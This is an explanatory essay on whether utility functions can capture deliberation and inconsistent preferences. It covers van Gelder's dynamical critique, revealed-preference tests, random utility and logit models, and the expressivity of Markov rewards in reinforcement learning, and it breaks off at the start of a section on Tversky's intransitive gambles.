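# Can utility functions represent deliberation over time and inconsistent preferences?

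## What does a utility function say, and what is it accused of leaving out?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome a person might end up with, giving higher numbers to the outcomes they prefer. Economists use utility functions to predict what people buy, and decision theorists use them to define rational choice. Real people don't fit this description neatly, because they waver, take longer over some choices than others, answer the same question differently on different days, and drop their own plans. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that utility theories cannot explain any of this, because they treat a person's values as fixed and don't describe how anyone reaches a decision. Whether he was right depends largely on what the utility function is for, and it helps to see first how little is required to have one.

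### From rankings to numbers

A utility function is built from a preference relation, which compares options in pairs. A person may find x at least as good as y, y at least as good as x, or both. If both hold, the person is indifferent, and if only the first holds, the person prefers x. The relation is complete if at least one of the two holds for every pair. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z.

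For a finite list of options, a utility function exists whenever preferences are complete and transitive. Each option's score can be the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. If x is better than y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as every option that y is at least as good as. The count for x also includes x itself, which the count for y does not, so x scores higher. Options the person is indifferent between get the same score. Infinite lists need an extra technical condition. The scores represent only the order of the options, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 10, 500 represent the same preferences. The construction does not depend on why the person ranks x above y, or on how much thought the ranking took.

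Under risk, the expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions behaves as if maximising this average. Two of the conditions are completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that any outcome, however good or bad, can be traded against something ordinary if its probability is small enough. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change their order of preference. The gaps between utilities now matter as well as their order, and only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

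### Two bets

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Kaj Sotala (2010) gives an example while summarizing work by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend. A person must take one of two bets, whose payoffs, given in units of utility, depend on which of two states of the world occurs.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
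| Bet A | +200 | −200 |
| Bet B | −500 | +500 |

Let state 1 have a probability of 0.6. Then A is worth 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 200 = 40, and B is worth −0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 500 = −100, so someone who maximises expected utility always chooses A. If p is the probability of state 1, A is worth 400p − 200 and B is worth 500 − 1000p. The two values are equal at p = 0.5, and A's is higher whenever p is above that. At p = 0.51 the values are 4 and −10; at p = 0.99 they are 196 and −490. The maximiser behaves identically in both cases, although the choice looks much closer in the first.

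The theory also has no term for how long the choice takes. But a person might well hesitate at p = 0.6, because B beats A by 700 in state 2, and anyone thinking about state 2 will be drawn to B.

### Van Gelder's three complaints

Van Gelder, in the passage of his 1995 paper that Sotala quotes, conceded quite a lot before he complained. He thought much of the mathematics elegant and useful as a description of optimal reasoning. He also knew that theorists had relaxed many of the standard assumptions to get closer to actual choices, with mixed success. His complaints are about what he thought virtually all of these repaired theories still lacked:

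1. They contain no account of the motivations that give an outcome its utility at a given time. In the example, +500 is simply a given.
2. They treat utilities as static, and so can't properly explain how and why utilities change, or why preferences are "often inconsistent and inconstant".
3. They offer no serious account of deliberation, "with its attendant vacillations, inconsistencies, and distress", and nothing on how the time spent deliberating relates to the choice.

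Van Gelder observed that all of these involve time, and he wondered whether the problem was fundamental to the idea of deciding by calculating expected utilities.

Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues (2023), in *Please Take a Minute*, tracked how people's decisions about benefiting others changed as they kept thinking. Over a minute, subjects came to care more about social efficiency (roughly, the total benefit to everyone), and their later choices differed systematically from their early ones. A utility function that fits the early choices would therefore fit the later ones badly, and the definitions above don't settle which function is really the person's. Kessler and colleagues doubt that such quick choices are a safe guide to people's welfare.

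### The two governors

Van Gelder illustrated his suspicion of the framework with an analogy from steam engineering. A steam engine has to turn its flywheel at a steady speed while the load keeps changing. One could build a device that repeatedly measures the speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the throttle. The blog post *What else could it be?* (2010) compares this computational solution with the centrifugal governor, which James Watt's engines used in the late eighteenth century. As Eliasmith (1997) explains in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, the governor has a spindle that turns with the flywheel and carries two hinged arms with weights at their ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and close the throttle; when it slows, they drop and open it.

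In van Gelder's treatment, the angle θ of the arms from the vertical obeys

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

where ω is the speed of the engine, n a gearing constant, g gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges (one prime marks a rate of change, two primes an acceleration). The spin throws the arms outward, gravity pulls them back, and friction damps the swing. At a constant speed the forces balance where cos θ = g/(l n²ω²), so a faster engine holds its arms wider. But the speed doesn't stay constant, since the arms move the throttle and the throttle changes the speed. Each quantity is always acting on the other, and at no moment does measuring stop and calculating begin.

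Van Gelder argued that utility theories have the structure of the calculating device. The agent first collects the options, probabilities and utilities, then computes the expected utilities, then acts. The scheme doesn't specify how long any step takes or what happens if circumstances change in the meantime. He wanted models of choice built like Watt's governor, from a few continuous quantities that influence one another in real time. His example was Townsend's motivational oscillatory theory, in which hunger, distance from food and eating affect one another in a cycle.

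Eliasmith accepted that the mathematics of dynamical systems is a valuable tool, but rejected most of the rest. He argued that van Gelder misused the word "computation" by defining it broadly but applying it as though it meant manipulating symbols. Van Gelder therefore classed neural-network models as non-computational, although the people who build them regard them as computers. Busemeyer and Townsend also described their own model in terms of computations that a neural system carries out.

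Eliasmith also denied that the governor could serve van Gelder's purpose. A Turing machine, the abstract device mathematicians use to define what an algorithm can do, marks out a precise class of systems, whereas the governor is a single physical device, and no formal test can settle whether a mind is "relevantly similar" to it. The governor is therefore only an illustration, and its lessons, such as that very different systems can perform the same task, were already familiar from neural networks. Finally, van Gelder had promised a dynamical model of high-level decisions, but motivational oscillatory theory models decisions about when to eat.

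The objection about eating is fair against that theory. It has much less force against decision field theory, the related model by Busemeyer and Townsend in which a preference builds up during deliberation, because that model deals with choices like the two bets. Eliasmith's other arguments barely affect the complaints about utility. Someone can agree that a dynamical system computes, and that a steam governor is a poor picture of a mind, and still want to know how long a person takes to settle on A. In *Moving beyond Metaphors* (2003), Eliasmith wanted to abandon both the governor and the Turing machine as pictures of the mind, and in *Dynamics, Control, and Cognition* he grants that many theories ignore time, often for practical reasons.

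The complaint about motivation also applies to van Gelder's own side. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in *Theories of structure versus theories of change* that decision field theory, too, takes preferences and motivations as given. Sotala noticed that the complaint about static utilities applies as well. In the 1993 version of the model, attention shifts but the payoffs stay fixed, so a person would always value an outcome they actually got by the same amount. Modeling a decision as a process in time instead of a calculation doesn't by itself explain where values come from or why they change.

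### An argument on LessWrong

Sotala's post of February 2010 brought the complaints to an audience that was used to talking about human utility functions. He did not deny that one could, in principle, model a person with an enormously complicated utility function. But he argued that many other formalisms could do the same, so we should ask which model is most useful and has the fewest assumptions that mislead intuition. One commenter replied that microeconomics predicts quite well with a very simple picture of rational behaviour, in which people buy less of a good when its price rises, other things equal. The commenter asked whether the added complexity of decision field theory was justified outside artificial laboratory tests. Sotala conceded that utility functions can be a useful simplification in some situations.

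The sharper exchange came in October 2011, under Phil Goetz's post *Morality is not about willpower*. Goetz had written that values and utility functions are models we construct to explain what we do, and that "the utility function is a product of (and predictor of) the behavior", however the brain produces that behaviour. Sotala replied with the governor and van Gelder's list, and Goetz answered item by item. He wrote that choosing which values to represent is already an account of motivation, that utilities don't have to be static, and that where preferences look inconsistent, one should look for the underlying ones. He also argued that the utility function itself models deliberation. People forget, he said, that a function can be anything a computer could compute, and that even a set of differential equations is an algorithm. A complicated computation takes time, which in his view accounts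 for the link between decision time and choice.

Goetz is right that a function can be complex and can depend on time, but his answer on deliberation is weaker. A function pairs inputs with outputs, and many programs can compute the same function, some quickly and some slowly. So the function doesn't determine how long a decision takes unless we also specify which program the person is running. The obvious program for the two bets does four multiplications, two additions and a comparison whether p is 0.51 or 0.99, so it would take as long on the easy call as on the close one.

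The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a further puzzle that arises if we subtract utility for computation. Suppose that working out which bet is better reduces utility by 5 units. Calculating and then taking A yields 35, while taking A straight away yields 40. The agent always does better by directly doing what the calculation would recommend, so it seems that a maximiser should never calculate. But a person who doesn't yet know that A is better can hardly follow this advice. A theory that subtracts utility for thinking has to specify what the agent knows beforehand, and Goetz's reply doesn't.

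Sotala replied that he had been asking whether utility functions were good models, and that neither he nor van Gelder had claimed they couldn't serve as models in principle. That left little to disagree about, because Goetz said he wasn't concerned with how good the models were. He wanted to be able to say that, given a person's values, there are right and wrong answers to what the person should do.

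### Three things "represent" can mean

Saying that a utility function represents a person can mean that it reproduces the choices the person has already made. This requirement is very weak. If someone took A on Monday and B on Tuesday at the same odds, a function that assigns high values to "A on Monday" and "B on Tuesday" meets it. Other commenters under Goetz's post argued at length about such trivial utility functions, which assign 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else.

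It can also mean that the function predicts choices nobody has seen yet. For example, the utilities in the table imply that a person who takes A at p = 0.6 will switch to B once p falls below a half, and this prediction may turn out to be wrong. The commenter's point about prices is also about prediction, so it can be correct even if no shopper has ever calculated an expected utility.

In the most demanding sense, the function, together with some rule for using it, describes the process by which the person decides. If the brain does not work by maximising a utility function, then, according to a comment on the post *distinctions when discussing utility functions*, attributing a change of preference to a change in the function is like reporting, perhaps accurately, that a body's centre of mass has moved without mentioning the body.

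Van Gelder's complaint about deliberation is persuasive mainly in this last sense, although one might also want to predict decision times. Goetz's claim that a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour concerns the first sense and, to some extent, prediction.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

Van Gelder's word "inconsistent" needs taking apart too, because people can fail to match a single fixed utility function in quite different ways.

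Preferences can be inconsistent between occasions. One commenter on Goetz's post agonised over whether to pirate expensive albums. About half the time he pirated them and felt bad, and the rest of the time he paid and didn't enjoy it. If nothing relevant differs between the albums, a strict preference can't produce this pattern. Indifference could, but indifferent people don't usually agonise. Another commenter thought that the price, the band or the risk of punishment would probably predict much of the variation. A sceptic replied that the list might have to include hunger and how rude the man's co-workers had been that day. Variety alone doesn't show inconsistency, however. Another participant deliberately ate lentil soup twice a week and a Big Mac once a week, which is a stable preference for a mixture.

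Preferences can also run in a cycle. Suppose someone compares flats on rent, light and distance from work, and prefers whichever flat wins on more counts. Flat X is best on rent, second on light and worst on distance. Flat Y is second on rent, worst on light and best on distance. Flat Z is worst on rent, best on light and second on distance. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. No numbers can satisfy u(X) > u(Y) > u(Z) > u(X), so this person violates transitivity even if their answers stay the same from day to day. In theory, a trader could keep moving this person around the cycle forever, charging a small fee for each swap. A commenter on Sotala's post wondered why nobody had got rich this way, and guessed that most people turn down clever-looking bets.

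In other cases the choice depends on what else is on offer. Penn Today's *People More Likely to Defer Making Decisions the Longer They Wait* gives an example from research by Sudeep Bhatia, in which a person is roughly indifferent between two cruises at the same price, one of them in the Caribbean. When a six-day Caribbean cruise is also offered at that price, the person chooses the longer Caribbean cruise most of the time. If each cruise has its own fixed utility, a third cruise that hardly anyone wants shouldn't break the tie between the other two.

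The remaining kind is inconsistency over time, in which a person makes a plan but wants to depart from it when the time comes, despite having learned nothing new. For example, a dieter might decide on Sunday to have soup on Tuesday, then order a burger on Tuesday instead. Ordering the burger because the soup has run out would not be inconsistent.

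## Can any behaviour be described as maximising utility?

Goetz claimed that a utility function can fit any behaviour, and a comment under Sotala's 2010 post describes a method that supports this. The method starts with any computable model of how a person turns what they see into what they do. At each step, it assigns a utility of 1 to the action the model predicts and 0 to every other action. An agent that always takes the action with the highest utility will then behave just like the person.

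The recipe also works when someone wavers. Suppose a person reaches for bet A, pulls back, reaches for B, pulls back again and finally takes A. Each of these five movements gets a 1, so the sequence scores 5, and any other sequence of five movements scores less. If the same person takes B without hesitation the next day, that gets a 1 too. By this method, a dieter who plans to have soup maximises utility whether they eat the soup or order a burger.

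A utility function built by this recipe predicts nothing, because the recipe would have fitted the opposite behaviour equally well. To fill in Wednesday's ones and zeros, we must already know what the person will do on Wednesday. If we learn that from a good psychological model, the prediction comes from that model, and the utility function only restates it. The commenter concluded that there is nothing wrong with utility-based models, but the recipe gives no reason to use one.

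### Fixing the outcomes first

For a claim about utility to have content, we have to list the possible outcomes before looking at the choices, and give each outcome the same utility whenever it occurs. If the outcomes are bundles of goods, "two coffees and four teas" has the same utility whatever the day or the prices. We also have to restrict the function's shape. Otherwise we could give every bundle a utility of 0, and any choice would be among the best available. Economists usually assume that utility is increasing, which means that more of one good and no less of the other is always better.

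Here are two weeks' purchases by a shopper who buys only coffee and tea.

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Purchase | Its cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | 10 | 8 |
| Week 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | 10 | 8 |

Here u(2, 4) is the utility of two coffees and four teas. In week 1, the shopper could have bought four coffees and two teas for 8 and spent the other 2 on two more coffees. They chose (2, 4) instead, so u(2, 4) ≥ u(6, 2), and because utility is increasing, u(6, 2) > u(4, 2). In week 2, they chose (4, 2) when they could have bought (2, 4) for 8 and added two teas, so u(4, 2) ≥ u(2, 6) > u(2, 4). Each of (2, 4) and (4, 2) would need a higher utility than the other, so no increasing utility function of the two goods, however complicated, fits both weeks.

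The economist Sydney Afriat showed in the 1960s that only contradictions of this sort can stop a shopper's purchases from fitting a utility function. A purchase x is "revealed at least as good" as y if the shopper bought x when y cost no more. The relation also extends along chains, so if x is revealed at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is revealed at least as good as z. The data are consistent if, whenever x is revealed at least as good as y, the shopper never bought y at prices that made x strictly cheaper. Afriat's theorem is that a finite list of prices and purchases fits some increasing utility function if and only if the list is consistent. If it is, at least one fitting function is also continuous and concave, so extra units of a good never become more valuable as one gets more of it.

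The theorem also supplies a numerical test. The data pass if we can find a utility Uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ × (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices)

where λₜ is roughly the utility of a little extra money at the time of purchase t. For the shopper this requires U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λs are positive. A computer can run the same check on a record of thousands of purchases.

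Passing the test may not mean much, though. A shopper who spends 10 each week on a random point on the line of affordable bundles fails only by landing in the wrong third of the line both times, which has a one in nine chance of happening. If someone's income grows so fast that each week's budget more than covers everything they could have afforded before, they can't fail at all. The test is demanding only when the budgets cross often.

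### Coffee after tea

The shopper's choices can still be described as maximising utility if we redefine the outcomes. The four coffees and two teas of week 2 came after a week of mostly tea, and perhaps coffee after tea is a different thing from coffee in general. If so, the bundle bought in week 2 isn't the one passed up in week 1, and the two inequalities don't contradict each other because they concern different outcomes. But any violation can be removed this way, since outcomes that are otherwise identical can be distinguished by their dates. If every outcome is unique, we are back to the utility function of ones and zeros.

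The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991). In his example, Maurice is choosing how to spend a holiday. He chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. These preferences look like a cycle, but Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

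Broome's rule is that we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason to prefer one stay at home to the other, Maurice has four options, and his preferences are not cyclic. If it isn't, he ought to be indifferent between the two stays, and his preferences are cyclic.

Under this rule the shopper has a fair defence, because people can reasonably get tired of tea. Appealing to the fact that the coffee was bought on the fourteenth of the month would not be a fair defence. The drawback is that whether Maurice violates transitivity now depends on which reasons for preferring things are good ones, and the formal conditions don't specify that.

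Someone who only wants to predict purchases can also check whether the new description rules anything out. If coffee is better after a week of tea, the shopper should buy more of it after such a week, even when prices haven't changed. If they don't, the new description is no more useful than one that distinguishes purchases by date.

### Does utility theory owe an account of the process?

Even if a shopper passed every such test, van Gelder would still want to know how they made up their mind. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that economics doesn't need to explain this. They were criticising neuroeconomics, which tries to bring brain research into the study of economic choice, and above all the programme that Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) set out in *Neuroeconomics*.

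Pesendorfer argues in the slides *The Idea of Neuroeconomics* that standard economic models make no assumptions about the brain, so no discovery about the brain can refute them. He illustrates this with risk aversion. Camerer and colleagues traced much risk-averse behaviour to fear, and fear largely to the amygdala, whereas in a finance textbook a person is risk averse if and only if their utility function for wealth is concave. Pesendorfer thinks it is pointless to ask which of these is truer, because the two disciplines use the same phrase for different abstractions.

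*"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out that Gul and Pesendorfer accept that psychological research can be useful to economists. They want economists to turn psychological ideas into claims about choices. Pesendorfer's model for this is David Kreps's 1979 work on the wish to keep one's options open.

Suppose someone has an even chance of winning a lottery. An expensive car would be worth 10 to them if they win and −10 if they lose, and buying nothing is worth 0 either way. Committing now to either choice has an expected utility of 0. Keeping both options open is worth 5, because the person can buy the car if they win and nothing if they lose. Kreps let the uncertainty be about the person's own future tastes, which nobody else can observe. He identified two conditions that determine how such a person could rank menus, the sets of options they will later choose from.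 Adding options never makes a menu worse, and if adding certain options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first brings none either. An experimenter can test both conditions using only people's choices between menus. Kreps changed the outcomes from items to menus, but he fixed what counted as an outcome before looking at any data.

The same treatment gives a less favourable result for a model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people feel losses relative to a reference point, the option they end up choosing. According to a proposition in the slides, this model allows the same choices as a complete preference relation that need not be transitive. Someone who observed only the choices could see a possible cycle but no sense of loss. Pesendorfer concedes that Kőszegi and Rabin would find this irrelevant, because they believe the sense of loss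 is real and set out to describe it.

In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer replied that part of the case against neuroeconomics is just a definition of economics that excludes evidence other than choices, and that a definition can't be debated. A 2006 Econlib post accepts that results in one field can't contradict results in another if the two are about different things, but similarly objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics separate by definition.

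Camerer agreed that economists can often describe apparent anomalies in terms of preferences, beliefs and constraints. For example, diners who drink alcohol tip about 15% of the bill instead of 13%, so an economist can call alcohol and tipping complements. Other cases are harder to describe this way. People ate less beef when the media wrote about "mad cow disease" than when they used the scientific name, bovine spongiform encephalopathy. An economist could say that the popular name conveyed new information, which Camerer doubted, or that beef with a frightening name is a different outcome, which would hardly satisfy Broome.

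Gul and Pesendorfer had also complained that their opponents had no example of reading a choice parameter from a brain scan. Camerer answered with an experiment on ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. He and his co-workers estimated each subject's aversion from their choices, and found that less averse subjects had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes. By extending this trend to zero activity, they predicted an aversion parameter of 0.85 for patients with damage there. The patients' choices later gave an estimate of 0.82. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the test covered a single parameter and extended a correlation beyond the people who produced it, but the researchers had used evidence about the brain to predict choices that nobody had yet observed.

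Others have challenged the boundary. Harrison and Ross, in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, defend one branch of neuroeconomics and object that Gul and Pesendorfer arbitrarily dismiss some variables about mental processing as unimportant while accepting others. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because no choice procedure could reveal all its content. Douglas Bernheim, in *The Psychology and Neurobiology of Judgment and Decision Making*, shares many of the sceptics' concerns and warns that vague appeals to the process of choice won't persuade them.

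Gul and Pesendorfer seem right that a model concerning only what people buy wouldn't be refuted if nobody ever multiplied a utility by a probability in their head. But by defending the model this way, they concede van Gelder's point about deliberation, because a model with no implications for the process can't explain it. The defence also leaves economists with a practical problem, because by Camerer's count about a dozen theories account for the standard experiments on ambiguity aversion. Those experiments can't settle which theory to use for new kinds of choice, but evidence about the process might.

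Money-pump arguments, like the one about the trader who charges for each swap around the cycle of flats, are about the separate question of what preferences a rational person would have. They are meant to show that cyclical preferences are a mistake, but people could still have them. Even the conclusion about rationality is contested. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws on recent work to argue that a rational agent need not have preferences that fit into one utility function.

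### Rewards that depend only on the present

The choice of outcomes has practical consequences in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying to maximise its total numerical reward. Researchers often assume that any goal can be expressed as a reward. They usually also require the reward to be Markov, meaning it may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier.

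In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. Alice might specify which policies (rules for acting in each state) are acceptable, rank the policies, or rank the possible sequences of states and actions. Abel and colleagues proved that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. No Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others.

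Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to choose a different action in each state. We can think of it as someone who has one drink in the morning and one in the evening, and wants a change, so that coffee after tea is good and so is tea after coffee. Suppose a Markov reward gives some number of points for each drink at each time of day, and write V for the total over the day. Then

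V(tea, coffee) + V(coffee, tea) = V(tea, tea) + V(coffee, coffee)

because both sides contain morning tea, morning coffee, evening tea and evening coffee once each. If the two varied days are equally good and nothing beats them, both of the monotonous days must be equally good as well. Nor can both varied days beat both monotonous ones by unequal amounts, since the left side would then be larger than the right. The preference is perfectly stable and has no cycles. It just can't be split into points for one drink at a time.

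Abel and colleagues found such cases among randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies, not only in contrived examples. They drew 200 sets at a time for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble the goals people have, so these results are weak evidence of how often a real designer would face this problem. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given environment or shows that none exists.

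Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a preference must be like for a Markov reward to exist. They started from preferences over whole histories of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. If these satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, there is a utility function u for histories, and a reward always exists in a loose sense, because we can reward each step by the amount it raises u. But that amount may depend on everything that happened before. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, the preferences must also meet a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, and then

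u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where t·h is the history h with the step t put in front of it, r(t) is the reward for t, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Putting the same first step in front of two histories can therefore weaken the preference between them, or wipe it out, but never reverse it.

The drinker violates this condition. By the formula,

u(tea, coffee) − u(tea, tea) = γ(tea) × [u(coffee) − u(tea)]

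u(coffee, tea) − u(coffee, coffee) = γ(coffee) × [u(tea) − u(coffee)]

with the drinks inside the square brackets taken in the evening. Wanting a change makes both left-hand sides positive. But the brackets have opposite signs, or are both zero, and the discounts are never negative, so at least one left-hand side has to be zero or less.

Adding memory to the state solves the problem, because if the evening state records the morning's drink, the reward can be one point for coffee in "evening after tea" and one point for tea in "evening after coffee". This is the same redescription as in the shopper example, but here the learner has to store the extra information. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others showed how to construct such states. A preference that depends on one earlier drink requires two versions of the evening state, and one that depends on the last ten drinks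 could require 1,024. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest reward machines, which keep track of the relevant parts of the past, and temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

Another option is to replace the single number with a reward that has several components. Miura proved, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), that for any set of deterministic policies, some such reward picks out that set. For the drinker, one component could count teas and another coffees, with at least one of each required. Bowling and colleagues point out that such schemes break at least one of the conditions for a utility function. They also argue that psychologists' evidence of human irrationality does not undermine their theorem, because the theorem is about which goals a reward can express, and a person may pursue such a goal badly.

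## Can random utility explain why the same person chooses differently on different occasions?

A person who takes bet A on Monday and bet B on Tuesday, at the same odds, can't be maximising one fixed utility function unless they are exactly indifferent between the bets. A random utility model explains the switch by drawing a new utility for each option at every choice. The person still maximises utility each time by taking the option with the highest draw. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced the idea in 1927.

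Of the two bets described earlier, A pays +200 in state 1 and −200 in state 2, while B pays −500 and +500. Suppose these payoffs stay fixed, but the weight w that the person puts on state 1 varies between occasions, following a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2. A's expected payoff exceeds B's by 1400w − 700, so the person takes A whenever w exceeds 0.5. This happens 69% of the time, because 0.5 is half a standard deviation below the mean. If the draws on two days are independent, the person will switch from one bet to the other 43% of the time (2 × 0.69 × 0.31).

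The closeness of the choice now matters, as it didn't for someone with a fixed weight. With a mean weight of 0.51 the person takes A 52% of the time, and with a mean of 0.99 they take it 99% of the time. (A normal weight sometimes exceeds 1, which makes no sense for a probability, but the person would take A in those cases anyway.)

### From noise to the logistic rule

In a random utility model, the utility of option A at a given moment is u(A) + ε, where u(A) is fixed and ε is noise. Thurstone assumed the noise was normally distributed. In 1959, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce modeled choice without mentioning noise. He gave each option a positive strength v, and made the chance of choosing an option equal to its share of the total strength of the available options. With strengths of 2 for coffee and 1 for tea, a person picks coffee two times in three.

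Luce's rule turns out to be a random utility model too, if the noise is independent across options and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance that Gumbel noise falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Let a = e^u(A) and b = e^u(B). Then the utility of A falls below x with probability exp(−a e^(−x)), and its density at x is the derivative of that, a e^(−x) exp(−a e^(−x)). A wins with a draw of x if B's draw is below x, so we multiply by exp(−b e^(−x)) and add up over all x:

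P(A over B) = ∫ a e^(−x) exp(−(a + b) e^(−x)) dx

Substituting s = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of a·exp(−(a + b)s) from 0 to infinity, which is a/(a + b). That is Luce's rule with strengths a and b. Dividing top and bottom by a gives the logistic rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

A utility difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. Each further option adds its own term to the denominator a + b. Machine learning researchers use the two-option case, which they call the Bradley-Terry model.

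The economist Daniel McFadden made the rule practical in the 1970s. He let u depend on measurable things, such as fare and journey length, and estimated from commuters' choices how much each mattered. He used this to forecast how many people would ride the Bay Area's new rail system before it opened.

The utilities in such a model do more than rank the options. If a person picks A over B more reliably than C over D, the utility gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between C and D. But choice frequencies show the size of a gap only relative to the noise. A person who picks A over B 73% of the time may have a gap of 1, or a gap of 10 with noise ten times as large, and no amount of this kind of choice data can distinguish the two.

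### What the noise could be

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, sort explanations of why a person's choices vary into three classes. The person's preferences may change, for instance with mood. The preferences may be stable, but the person sometimes fails to pick the better option. Or the person may vary their choices on purpose.

The noise may also stand for circumstances the observer can't see, with nothing random about the person. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example. Jim meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She always picks the one nearer to where she has just taught, which ranks them A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Jim doesn't know this.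 He sees her pick A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time, and begins to doubt her rationality. Yet her preferences were consistent at every moment, and Jim could have predicted every choice from her timetable.

A frequency of 69% is compatible with all of these readings, but they have different implications for what is good for the person. If the noise is error, someone who takes B at w = 0.6 has made a mistake and might thank us for correcting it, whereas if the noise is taste or circumstance, there is nothing to correct.

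### What the models rule out

A utility function of ones and zeros fits anything, so it is worth checking that random utility doesn't.

*Regularity* means that adding an option never raises an existing option's share of choices. If 50% of diners choose soup over a burger, adding salad to the menu can't raise soup's share to 60%. As Busemeyer and Diederich (2002) explain in *Survey of decision field theory*, random utility models satisfy regularity because whenever soup has the highest of the three utility draws, it also has a higher draw than the burger. This assumes only that adding salad doesn't change how the utilities of soup and burger are distributed.

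Luce's rule is stricter. It gives each option its own strength, so the ratio of two options' shares stays the same whatever else is on offer. This is one form of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Suppose someone chooses coffee and tea equally often, and the café adds a second brand of tea that tastes the same. Luce's rule predicts that each of the three will be chosen a third of the time, so coffee drops from 50% to 33%. We would expect coffee to stay near 50% while the two teas split the rest. A Thurstone model can predict this if the two teas share the same noise, so that being in the mood for tea raises the utility of both.

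The weak form of *stochastic transitivity* requires that if a person picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they pick x over z at least half the time. The strong form requires that, under the same conditions, they pick x over z at least as often as the higher of the other two rates. Any model with one fixed value per option and the same noise for every pair satisfies the strong form, because the difference in value between x and z is the sum of the differences between x and y and between y and z. For example, if the noise is normal and the person picks x over y 69% of the time and y over z 69% of the time, they pick x over z 84% of the time.

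Strong transitivity can fail when some pairs of options are easier to compare than others. Let x be a week in Rome plus ten dollars, y a week in Rome, and z a week on a beach. Everyone chooses x over y. Someone torn between Rome and the beach chooses y over z half the time. Strong transitivity then requires this person to choose x over z every time, but an extra ten dollars wouldn't settle that choice. A single noise level can't represent both the easy comparison between the two Rome options and the hard comparison of either one with the beach.

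The most general random utility model lets any ranking of the options apply at any moment, with any probabilities. It can violate even weak transitivity, as Jim's adviser does, but it isn't empty. If x beats y and y beats z at the same moment, x beats z as well, and so

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

which Regenwetter and colleagues call the triangle inequality. Somebody who picks x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time must pick x over z at least 80% of the time, however their tastes move about.

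| Condition | Luce's rule, McFadden's logit | Normal noise, equal and independent | Normal noise, any correlations | Any mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share ratios (independence) | required | not required | not required | not required |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | required | required | not required | not required |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | required | required | required | not required |
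| Triangle inequality | required | required | required | required |
| Regularity | required | required | required | required |

The stricter models at the top of the table do poorly when options have several attributes, as holidays do. According to Busemeyer and Diederich, experiments since the 1970s have repeatedly found violations of independence, which rules out Luce's rule as a general account. The stricter models can hold up when options are simple, such as lines that differ only in length. In *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, people chose between lines, and 54 of 56 triples satisfied strong transitivity, which was also the median result in simulated data.

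### Tversky's gambles

The best-known attack on transitivity is an experiment by Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He used five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
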